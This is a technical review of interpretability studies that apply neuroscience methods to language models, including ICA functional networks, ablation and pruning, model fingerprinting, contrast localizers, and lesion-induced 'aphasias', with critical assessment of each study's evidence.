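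The third step works because a mixture of independent sources is usually closer to a Gaussian than the sources are. For each component, FastICA starts with a random direction w and repeatedly applies

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{E}\{z\,g(w^{\top}z)\}-\mathrm{E}\{g'(w^{\top}z)\}\,w$$

where z is the whitened data, E is an average over the data, and g is often the hyperbolic tangent. After each update it rescales w to length 1 and keeps it perpendicular to the other directions. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, give a reason to expect the method to suit language models. A direction that stands for something specific should be strongly active on a few tokens and quiet on the rest, which is far from a bell curve.

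An example with four tokens and two sources, s₁ = (0, 0, 1, 1) and s₂ = (0, 1, 0, 1), shows how components can overlap. Neuron P's activations are 2s₁ + s₂, or (0, 1, 2, 3), while Q's are s₂ and R's are s₁. P correlates with R at 0.89 and with Q at 0.45, and Q and R are uncorrelated. A method that assigns each neuron to only one group must separate P from at least one of the others or put all three together. In the mixing matrix, the rows for P, Q and R are (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so P belongs to both components.

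The sources here are patterns over tokens, or over time in a brain scan, and each column of A lists how strongly every neuron takes part in one source. Brain researchers often use spatial ICA instead, which makes each row of X one brain image. The sources are then maps of the brain, and the method makes these maps independent. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* that the networks in this version are the rows of S, not part of A. Independent maps can still overlap. For example, two maps that each cover a random tenth of the brain would share about a hundredth of it.

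Both versions give every unit a weight in every component. To turn a component into a set of units, the analyst keeps those whose weights exceed a threshold. A unit can pass the threshold in several components or in none.

### Networks in three language models

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied FastICA to GPT-2 and two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base. They treated each number in the output of every layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) as a neuron, which gives 9,216 neurons across GPT-2's 12 layers. An MLP expands a token's list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the list back to its original length. Many other studies use "neuron" for a number in the expanded list, which is often four times as long.

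The inputs were news articles, encyclopedia entries, mathematics problems and computer code. Liu and colleagues ran ICA on 100 samples from each source together to obtain ten template networks, then decomposed another 100 samples individually and looked for networks that resembled the templates. They counted two networks as similar if their intersection over union, the number of shared units divided by the total number of distinct units in the two networks, was more than 20%. Two networks of 30 units each would need to share at least 11. They chose this cut-off because networks with that much overlap look reasonably similar by eye. They do not give the threshold for deciding whether a unit belongs to a network.

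GPT-2 produced 2,716 matches with the templates across the four kinds of text, Qwen produced 648, and ChatGLM produced only 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are too few to show them. Researchers could test this explanation by using more components and longer texts. The evidence so far for recurring networks is good in GPT-2 and almost absent in ChatGLM. It is mixed in Qwen, where two templates account for most matches.

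### Removing the networks and keeping only the networks

The team next ablated the networks, which it calls masking. On AG News, where the model must name the topic of a news article, GPT-2 normally scores 86%. Masking one network of 36 units lowered this to 57%, and masking any of three others left it between 66% and 70%. Masking any of the remaining six lowered accuracy by at most about two points. Size doesn't explain the difference, since masking one 15-unit network left accuracy at 85% and masking another of the same size left it at 68%.

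The sizes of the ten networks add up to 366 units, but masking all ten removes less than 2% of GPT-2's units, or at most 184, so many units must belong to more than one network. Masking all ten left accuracy at 56%, hardly lower than masking only the most damaging network. The four damaging networks may share a few crucial units, which the team could check by masking only those units.

In the opposite experiment, Liu and colleagues decomposed the activity into 10, 64, 128, 256 or 512 networks, kept every neuron that belonged to at least one, and masked the rest. They report that keeping less than a tenth of the MLP neurons was enough to match the full model's performance. The table shows results for GPT-2, fine-tuned for each task. The last column gives the smallest set tested that scored no more than one point below the unmasked model.

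| Task | Unmasked | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 | 22.9% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 8.2% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 87.6 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 9.4% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 | 14.7% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 68.5 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 13.5% |
| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 87.5 | 85.7 | 68.1 | 34.4% |
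| News topic (AG News) | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 13.9% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 | 10.3% |

By this standard, the claim holds for two of the eight tasks. On AG News, 9.0% of the units came within 1.5 points, so a third task would pass under a looser standard. ChatGLM needed more than 10% of its units on every task. Elsewhere in the paper, the team says about 10% keeps performance acceptable, which fits the results better.

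Some of the scores from the larger models are also weak evidence. With 64 or more networks, Qwen and ChatGLM both score exactly 69.13% on CoLA, which is what a model gets by calling every sentence acceptable. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, the unmasked models score 40% and 11%, less than guessing would give. Matching these scores does not show that a masked model can do the task.

The damage from masking the networks is more convincing evidence, at least in GPT-2. Masking fewer than 184 units chosen by ICA did far more damage than masking about 1,380 chosen at random. But random sets don't control for how active the units are. Liu and Han note that a few dimensions of a language model's activations have unusually large values. The 2025 procedure centres each unit's activity but does not put the units on a common scale, so units whose activity varies widely tend to get large weights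 in A and are more likely to pass the threshold. Such units could appear in many networks and do great damage when masked, whether or not they work together. A better comparison would mask the same number of units whose activity varies just as widely but that don't belong to the same network.

In Qwen, masking ten networks reduced accuracy to exactly zero on five of seven tasks. Guessing would score higher, so the model had stopped giving usable answers, and the result does not show that it lost any particular skill. For the larger models, the only comparison with random masking is ChatGLM's summary of a single article. ChatGLM wrote a fluent summary with 15% of its units masked at random. Masking one network at a time often produced gibberish, but the summary was still readable, though flawed, after masking the largest network, which has 4,016 of the 114,688 units. Masking a network of 1,795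 units left only a fragment.

The experiment that kept a tenth of the models' units did not test how well the models would do with a random tenth. It also does not show that the other nine tenths of the MLP are unnecessary. Each unit the team kept is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the middle of its MLP, so those neurons must still run. The team did not mask the attention heads either.

A set of units that is enough for a task is a union of up to 512 networks, and some of its units may matter individually, so it is not necessarily a module. The 2025 tests also do not show whether masking a single network hurts one task more than others, the kind of comparison that Hod and colleagues made across image classes. The abstract of Liu and colleagues' January 2026 revision drops the claim that a subset of networks is sufficient, and adds that amplifying the networks' neurons can improve either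 general or task-specific performance.

### Whether the grouping adds anything

The group's pruning study comes closer to testing this, because it compares ICA with methods that score neurons individually. To shrink a model permanently, Liu and colleagues ran canonical ICA, a spatial version that brain researchers use to combine data from many people. It reduces the data to K dimensions and then runs FastICA. This time the team recorded neurons in the middle of the MLPs, put them all on the same scale, and analyzed each layer separately. They extracted 128 networks from each batch of 40 texts and kept the neurons that belonged to any network from any batch.

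Removing 20% of Vicuna-7B in this way raised its perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 11.3 to 16.4. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Pruning the same share with FLAP, an existing method that ranks neurons by how much their activity fluctuates, raised perplexity to 16.7. With 30% removed, perplexity was 26.0 using the networks and 24.8 using FLAP. Both FLAP results omit a correction that the method normally applies after pruning. The networks are therefore a reasonable way to choose neurons, but grouping neurons had no consistent advantage over ranking them individually.

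These results also make it unlikely that most of a model is unnecessary. Removing 20% noticeably harms performance on general text, although the comparison is only approximate because the 2025 experiment kept a separate set of units for each task.

ICA can be unreliable on this kind of data. When Liu and Han ran FastICA on GPT-2's raw activations for a million tokens, it converged in only two of 12 layers. Rescaling each token's activations to the same overall size raised this to eight, and accepting layers where at least 95% of the components had converged raised it to ten. The 2025 study does not report whether its decompositions converged or how much the networks vary between random starts.

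Liu and Han's components are directions in a model's activations, much like SAE features, rather than sets of neurons. By reading the text that activated them, people identified components for word forms, local grammar, phrase templates and repetition over long distances. ICA can therefore find components that people can label, but someone has to examine each one, and the 2025 study identifies its networks only by number.

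### Fingerprints of model families

A network does not need a label to be useful for identifying a model. Developers sometimes copy an openly released model, alter it a little, and present it as their own. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, short for Functional Network Fingerprint, test for this by comparing the networks in two models:

1. Run the same ten texts from WikiText-2 through both models and record the outputs of a layer.
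2. Use canonical ICA to extract 64 networks from each model, and keep the units in each network whose weights exceed a fixed cut-off.
3. For each text, average the activity of a network's units at each token. This gives the network a time course.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the time courses of every pair of networks, one from each model, and average it over the texts.

The fingerprint score is the highest of these averages:

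$$\text{FNF}=\max_{i,j}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_{ij}^{(n)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between network i of the first model and network j of the second on text n, and N is the number of texts. Because the score is the best of 4,096 pairs, it will be above zero even for unrelated models, so the meaningful result is how much higher related models score than unrelated ones.

| Models compared | Relationship | Score |
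|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | fine-tuned | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B | fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.60 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B | successive versions | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | copied weights, with layers added | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | same series, different sizes | 0.54 |
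| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | same series, different sizes | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | different families | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | same architecture, trained separately | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and ChatGLM3-6B | different families | 0.17 |

All the related pairs score higher than the unrelated ones. REEF, an older method that compares the overall geometry of the activations, gives the unrelated models Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B a score of 0.86, while the fingerprint gives them 0.26.

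Liu and colleagues also tried to disguise the models. After they removed half the parameters from LLaMA2 and Vicuna with four pruning methods, the scores against the originals ranged from 0.50 to 0.97. A model made by merging three others scored between 0.84 and 0.96 with each of its sources. Shuffling the order of the neurons left the score above 0.99, as it should. REEF's score also withstood the shuffling, but it fell almost to zero for one pruned version of Vicuna, where the fingerprint still scored 0.68.

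The lowest score between related models, 0.46, is close to the highest between unrelated models, 0.38. LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B score 0.83 in the main results and 0.87 in the appendix, both times on WikiText-2, so a difference of 0.04 can arise without any change in the models. The score also depends on the number of components. With 10 components instead of 64, the two ChatGLM versions score only 0.32, lower than Qwen and LLaMA3 do with 64. Liu and colleagues treat the score as an indicator and set no strict cut-off, which seems wise with so few unrelated pairs.

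Differences in tokenization may also help separate the families. Models from different families often split the same text into different tokens, so the fiftieth token in one model may come from a different word than the fiftieth in the other. The procedure compares time courses token by token but does not align them first. A mismatch would lower the score between families even if their networks behaved alike. Testing each pair on passages that both models tokenize identically would remove the problem.

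A high score does not prove copying either. Solar-10.7B, which reuses Mistral's weights, scores about the same as two successive versions of ChatGLM. The method can show that two models are related, but an accusation of theft would need more evidence.

Matching networks in different models can consist of different units. The best-matched networks in LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber share no unit positions. When the team averaged the activity in Amber and OpenLLaMA at the positions of LLaMA2-7B-chat's networks, the correlations with the original networks' activity were close to zero. In models fine-tuned from LLaMA2, the correlations averaged between 0.32 and 0.89. Fine-tuned models evidently inherit the positions of many networks along with the weights, while separately trained models do not develop them in the same places.

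The networks also match without meaningful text. LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B score 0.74 on strings of random tokens, but only 0.44 on short movie reviews of about ten tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that input length matters most. For instance, activity that depended on a token's position in the input could recur in both models without being related to grammar, facts or reasoning. A component can therefore be stable enough to identify related models without having an identifiable function.

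## Task contrasts that locate language and reasoning units

With a localizer, researchers start with a label, such as "language", and look for units that fit it, whereas with ICA they group the units first and label the groups later. To find the language regions of a person's brain, neuroscientists show the person sentences and matched strings of non-words in a scanner, then keep the regions that respond more to the sentences. Researchers can give a language model the same two sets of texts and select units in the same way.

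Clustering compares units across all the recorded inputs, whereas a localizer reduces each unit to one number, the difference between its responses to two sets of inputs. The result therefore depends on the second set (the control condition) as much as on the first. Suppose one unit has an average response of 5 to sentences, 1 to non-words and 5 to computer code, and another has 5, 4 and 1. A language localizer could use either non-words or code as the control, but the first unit scores higher with non-words and the second scores higher with code. A localizer also defines only a single parcel and leaves most units unassigned, and two localizers can pick the same unit.

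### A scanning protocol for a small model

In a block design, a volunteer in a scanner alternates between a task and something else, and researchers look for brain areas whose activity follows the alternation. *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to Galactica, a language model with 125 million parameters. The model continued prompts about one field, such as paleontology or pathology, during "on" blocks and prompts about something else during "off" blocks. Each experiment had ten "on" and eleven "off" blocks, with up to ten generated tokens per block.

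The team fitted a linear model to each of 259,744 layer outputs, with terms for the baseline and the difference between "on" and "off" tokens. An output counted as active if the difference passed a Bonferroni-corrected threshold, which becomes stricter as the number of tests grows. The sets of active outputs for medical imaging and pathology overlapped most. The team then built a template for each field from outputs that were active in at least three of four runs. In a fifth run, choosing the best-matching template correctly identified all five fields.

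When the "on" blocks contained random words or random topics, no outputs were consistently active. The procedure can therefore return an empty set, which is useful in a localizer. But texts about paleontology contain different words from other texts, so the active outputs may respond to vocabulary rather than topic. Nencka and colleagues also treated every token as a separate observation, although tokens generated from the same prompt depend on each other. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

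### The language network in language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, all taken directly from brain research. They cut each text off at 12 tokens and recorded the model's activity at the last token. Each unit is one position in the list of numbers that a layer outputs for each token. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers that each output 4,096 numbers per token, which gives 131,072 units.

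For each unit, the team calculated Welch's t, a standard statistic for comparing two averages:

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_S-\bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_S^2}{n_S}+\dfrac{s_N^2}{n_N}}}$$

Here x̄ is the unit's average response to sentences (S) or non-words (N), s² is the variance of its responses, and n is the number of texts, 240 for each set. A unit gets a high t if it responds more to sentences than to non-words and does so consistently. The 1% of units with the highest t form the model's "language network", which has 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B.

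The study located these units in 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters and tested how the units in ten of those models respond to new texts. Like human language regions, the units responded most strongly to new sentences. They responded less to scrambled sentences, to sentences whose content words had been replaced with non-words, and to scrambled versions of those altered sentences. They also responded more strongly to sentences than to arithmetic, C++ code or random characters. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern.

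The team then ablated the language units in the same ten models and, for comparison, three random sets with the same number of units. It tested the models on SyntaxGym, which covers grammar; BLiMP, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in a pair; and GLUE, which is a set of broader language tasks. The table shows the ten models' average scores.

| Benchmark | Unablated | Top 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
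|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 62.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 71.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing the top 1% of units lowered scores by 28 points on average, compared with about 2 for random units, and the drop was larger in every model. Six of the ten models fell to between 49% and 56% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. The smallest ablation, 0.125% of units, had less consistent effects, lowering Gemma-2B's score by 24 points but LLaMA-3.1-8B's by less than 2.

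The random sets match the language units in number but not in position. Language units cluster in certain layers, while random ones are spread over the whole model, and concentrated damage may do more harm. Random units from the same layers would make a better comparison. There were also only three random sets. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 1% of units lowered performance by 9 points, far more than in the other models, perhaps because one of the sets happened to include something essential. Even so, the gap between removing language units and removing random ones is large enough that the localizer must be finding units the models depend on.

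AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the language units to predict fMRI recordings from the human language system. They fitted a regression to part of the data and measured how well its predictions correlated with the rest. Small sets of language units predicted the recordings better than random units did. This advantage was statistically significant for sets of up to 0.0625% of the model's units on one dataset and up to 0.25% on the other. At 1%, the size used to define the language network, the advantage was not significant on either dataset, so these results do little to support that definition.

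### Lesions scored as aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, and it can spare other abilities. Kean et al. (2026) found that people with severe aphasia still performed normally on logic tasks, and that logical reasoning did not engage the brain's language network in healthy adults. Language models do not show this separation. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand the question, so it fails any task given in words. With its language units ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Benchmark scores don't distinguish a loss of language from this kind of general breakdown.

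Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, looked more closely at how language fails. They lesioned five models of about 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, without using a localizer. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights to zero in one of a layer's seven weight matrices, four in attention and three in the MLP.

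The lesioned models then answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a clinically based test adapted for written text. The battery tests production of connected text, word comprehension, sentence comprehension and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the 112,426 outputs for the battery's 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech transcripts. Of these, 1,000 came from each of five diagnostic groups and 1,000 from people without aphasia. The comparison with humans excluded two symptoms that concern pauses.

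| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Anomia (failure to find a word) | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The overall rates depend on the mix of texts, since both columns include texts from undamaged speakers or models, and many lesions were mild. But adding undamaged texts lowers the rate of every symptom by the same proportion, so it cannot explain why the models often repeat themselves and almost never show anomia. The method of generating text may explain part of this pattern. The models always output the most likely next token, which encourages loops, and Roll and colleagues report that repetition depended on this method.

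Symptoms also combined differently in human and model texts. Of the 561 texts that language specialists labelled directly, 50 of the 306 human texts matched the pattern of a classical aphasia syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model texts. Earlier studies had claimed that lesioned models reproduce recognized types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues agree that some lesions resemble certain types more than others, but find much larger differences when they count all the symptoms.

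The location of a lesion made some difference. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. MLP lesions tended to produce vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions caused relatively more problems with fluency and sound structure. This contrast appeared in all three model families and remained when the scorer was changed, but it was small, with no single symptom shifting more than 2.2 percentage points from the average over all lesions.

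Symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Several grammatical symptoms peaked after damage to the earliest layers, and several semantic symptoms peaked after damage in the first half of the model. Fluency and phonological symptoms peaked after damage about 60% of the way through the model, and lesions beyond about 70% of its depth had almost no effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, even removing a component from a whole layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the results for small models may not carry over to larger ones without heavier lesions.

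Roll and colleagues suggest that human aphasia reflects how the brain learns and processes language, and that damage to other language systems need not produce the same syndromes. Their results support this for the lesions they tested, but zeroing weights throughout a matrix is an unselective form of damage. Running the same tests on models with their localized language units ablated would show whether more selective damage produces symptoms closer to those of human aphasia.

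### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted two localizers for other abilities. The first targets the multiple-demand network, a set of human brain regions that respond more to hard tasks than to easy ones. It compares activity on 100 hard sums, which use numbers between 100 and 200, with activity on 100 easy sums, which use numbers up to 20. The second targets theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. It compares ten stories in which someone holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or text is out of date. For both localizers, the team averaged each unit's activity over all the tokens in a text.

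It tested the reasoning units on a four-choice version of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. For theory of mind, it used ToMi, a set of two-choice questions about stories in which an object is moved while a character is present or absent. The next table shows accuracy before and after ablating the top 1% of units for each localizer, with random sets of units for comparison. The last three columns cover only the ToMi stories with a false belief.

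| Model | MATH, unablated | Reasoning units removed | Random removed | False belief, unablated | Theory-of-mind units removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 28.0 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 |
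| LLaMA-2-13B | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 34.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

On MATH, removing the reasoning units was clearly worse than removing random ones in only three models: Phi-3.5, LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-1.1. The scores by level offer little support for AlKhamissi and colleagues' claim that the damage in these models grew with the difficulty of the problem, as they had expected. Phi-3.5 lost 14 points on the easiest problems and 5 on the hardest, while Gemma lost 3 to 5 points at every level. LLaMA-2-13B fits the claim better because it lost points only above the easiest level, but it started at 29%, barely above guessing.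 On the hardest problems, though, all three scored lower without their reasoning units than without random ones.

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral, LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on false-belief stories by 14 to 16 points, compared with 4 to 10 for random units. Removing 2% of units instead of 1% reduced Mistral's accuracy on these stories to 40%, compared with 67% for random units. Its accuracy on stories where the character's belief was true rose from 66% to 72%. The model may have lost the ability to track beliefs, or it may have become more likely to answer with the object's final location.

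Results from other models call for caution. Phi-3.5 fell to 17.8% after ablation of either its theory-of-mind units or random units, while its score on true beliefs rose to at least 97% in both cases. Removing almost any units seems to push it towards one kind of answer. Qwen2.5-3B lost 5 points after losing its theory-of-mind units and 35 after losing random ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B had no measurable skill to lose, since it scored only 10% before any ablation.

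The same group soon ran a larger test, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), on 11 language models and 5 that also take images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They compared removing the top 1% of units with removing 15 random sets or the least active 1%, and graded the models' written answers. On three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones, removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing random units or the least active ones. On MATH, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones.

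Removing the arithmetic units also hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the localizers did not distinguish the units causally relevant to each task, and they suggest broader sets of stimuli. Their study deserves more weight than the handful of positive cases in the earlier one because it used 16 models and more random sets.

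Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region hurts one skill more than another and damage to a second region does the reverse. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) applied this test to neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 models. It ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, an estimate of how much each one affects the model's errors, because a neuron can be very active without being needed. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a double dissociation.

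Testing ablated models on unrelated tasks can also help reveal general damage. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ablates units selected by several theory-of-mind localizers in 13 models, then measures the effect on analogies and object tracking as well as theory of mind.

### What depends on the cut-off and the control

Selecting the top 1% of units always returns a network, so the number of units returned is not evidence that the network exists. If no unit in LLaMA-3-8B had a real preference for sentences, about 1% would have a t above 2.3 by chance, and the rule would still select 1,310 units. A strict significance threshold, like the one used for Galactica, would normally select none in that case.

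New stimuli provide a better test, since units chosen by luck should not keep their preference. The language units did keep theirs. An untrained model would be a further check, because non-words break into unusual tokens, and some units might respond differently to these without any knowledge of language. The theory-of-mind units are more doubtful because each set has only ten stories, so a few unusual ones can determine which units rank highest. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the small number of stories may also be why these units are more scattered across layers than the others.

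The cut-off can also be too strict. The average benchmark score fell from 73 to 61, 56, 48 and 45 as the team removed 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of the language units. These scores don't identify where a network ends, and a smaller or larger percentage would have been as easy to defend. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that 1% may not be the right size for the two reasoning localizers.

The group's next study shows how much the control condition matters. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) arranged the units of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which handles text, images and sound, on a single artificial sheet. They fine-tuned the model so that neighbouring units respond alike, and found clusters for language, multiple demand and theory of mind.

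They report the selectivity of each cluster as d′, the gap between the responses to the two conditions relative to their spread. It was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for multiple demand and 0.15 for theory of mind. If responses follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1.39 means that a random sentence produces a stronger response than a random string of non-words 84% of the time. A false-belief story produces a stronger response than a false-photograph story only 54% of the time, where chance would be 50%. All three differences were highly significant (p < 0.001), but each test included about 600 units, enough for a difference to be significant even when it is too small to show that the units specialize.

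The 2026 study also changed the multiple-demand contrast. In 2025, the group compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, but in 2026 it compared arithmetic with the questions about false beliefs and photographs. The new contrast could select any unit that responds more to numbers than to prose, even if the arithmetic is easy. The old contrast had a different weakness, because the harder problems use larger numbers, which have more digits and may break into more tokens. Neither contrast would cover all reasoning in a human brain, since Kean et al. found that inductive reasoning recruits the multiple-demand network while deductive reasoning draws on other regions.

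The 2026 study did suppress clusters involved in perception, and this impaired perception. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compare circuits across 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They point out that, for reasoning, the group tested neither the causal role of the units nor whether the sets overlap. Applying both multiple-demand contrasts to one model and counting the units they share would show whether "multiple-demand" refers to the same units in both studies.

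## Two tests of whether cognitive skills have their own modules

A localizer picks out units for one ability at a time, so it cannot show how far different abilities depend on different units. To measure that, researchers have to find the units behind many skills in the same model and compare them. Two studies have done this, with opposite results. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found that skills in a language model do not group by cognitive function. Han and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks and found that skills largely do group by cognitive function.

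Both studies take their categories from research on people. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the evidence that the human brain handles language separately from other kinds of thinking. That evidence covers the logic tasks that Kean et al. studied, as well as arithmetic, computer code and reasoning about other people's beliefs, none of which engages the brain's language network.

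On this basis, Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, getting the form of language right, from functional competence, using language to reason, recall facts or deal with other people. They suggest that a model would need to master both to use language as people do, and that this could require separate mechanisms. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note that some critics of this account of the brain object to its heavy reliance on fMRI, while others doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all.

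### From skills to weight matrices

No text exercises planning or empathy alone, so Bhandari and colleagues used datasets to link skills to parts of a model. They worked out which skills each dataset requires and which parts of the model it depends on, then combined the two sets of results.

For the first step, they took 53 skills from the cognitive science literature and sorted them into four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They also collected 174 datasets of multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to common sense. GPT-3.5 read up to 100 questions from each dataset and listed the skills each question requires. The strength of the link between a skill and a dataset is the number of those questions tagged with that skill.

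A language model chose these tags, and they may have little to do with how another model answers the questions. The list of skills also includes auditory processing speed and echoic memory (the brief memory for sounds), which written questions can hardly test.

The second step used three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. Each model has 32 layers with seven weight matrices per layer, for a total of 224 matrices that hold about 30 million weights each on average. Bhandari and colleagues call each matrix a module, though it is a single node in their graph.

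To find out which matrices a dataset depends on, they pruned the model separately for each dataset. They used LLM-Pruner, an existing method that estimates how much the model's error on a dataset would change if a weight w were set to zero. Leaving out a second-order correction, the estimate is

$$I_w \approx \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,w\right|$$

where L is the error. The method removes the weights with the lowest scores, either in blocks such as a whole attention head or in channels that run through many layers. Bhandari and colleagues then calculated the link between dataset j and matrix k:

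$$D_{jk}=\bigl(1-|\Delta \mathrm{acc}_j|\bigr)\times\frac{\text{weights kept in matrix }k}{\text{all weights in matrix }k}$$

Here Δacc is the change in accuracy after pruning. This factor is the same for every matrix, so it changes how much a dataset counts but not how the matrices compare within that dataset. A dataset counts for less if pruning sharply lowers the model's accuracy on it, since the remaining weights are evidently not enough for it.

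The two sets of links combine into a table of skills and matrices. If S is the number of questions in dataset j that need skill i, then

$$L_{ik}=\sum_j S_{ij}\,D_{jk}$$

This table gives two graphs, through a method network scientists call projection. The skill graph connects skills that share matrices, and the weight of each edge is the product of the two skills' links to a matrix, summed over all matrices. The matrix graph connects matrices that share skills, and its edge weights are the corresponding sums over all skills.

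A small example shows what the procedure does to differences between skills. Suppose GPT-3.5 tags 90 of 100 mathematics questions and 60 of 100 social questions with "reasoning", and none of the mathematics questions but 80 of the social ones with "empathy". Matrix X keeps 80% of its weights when the model is pruned for mathematics and 70% when it is pruned for the social questions, while matrix Y keeps 70% and 80%. If accuracy does not change, the links are:

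| | Matrix X | Matrix Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 114 | 111 |
| Empathy | 56 | 64 |

Empathy depends a little more on Y. But the largest difference in the table is between the two skills: reasoning has about twice as many links as empathy to both matrices, because GPT-3.5 chose it more often. The Louvain algorithm corrects for this by comparing each edge with the value predicted from its nodes' totals, which leaves only a small signal. If pruning left the same share of each matrix whatever the dataset, the edges would match the prediction almost exactly, and there would be no modules to detect.

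### Communities without cognitive categories

Bhandari and colleagues first thinned out the links with a method that preserves the graph's overall structure but gives a slightly different graph each time. They then ran the Louvain algorithm, and for the matrix graph they combined the results of 100 runs.

The communities in the skill graph did not match the four categories, so the models did not organize skills as the textbooks do. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models, both pruning methods and every level of sparsity (the share of weights removed), which means that a skill's community gives almost no information about its category. Heavier pruning reduced the models' accuracy without changing the index.

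The communities in the matrix graph differed in the skills they were linked to. A chi-square test, which checks whether counts differ between groups by more than chance, gave p-values below 0.05 in every condition. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that each community has its own mix of skills, though the mixes do not match the cognitive categories.

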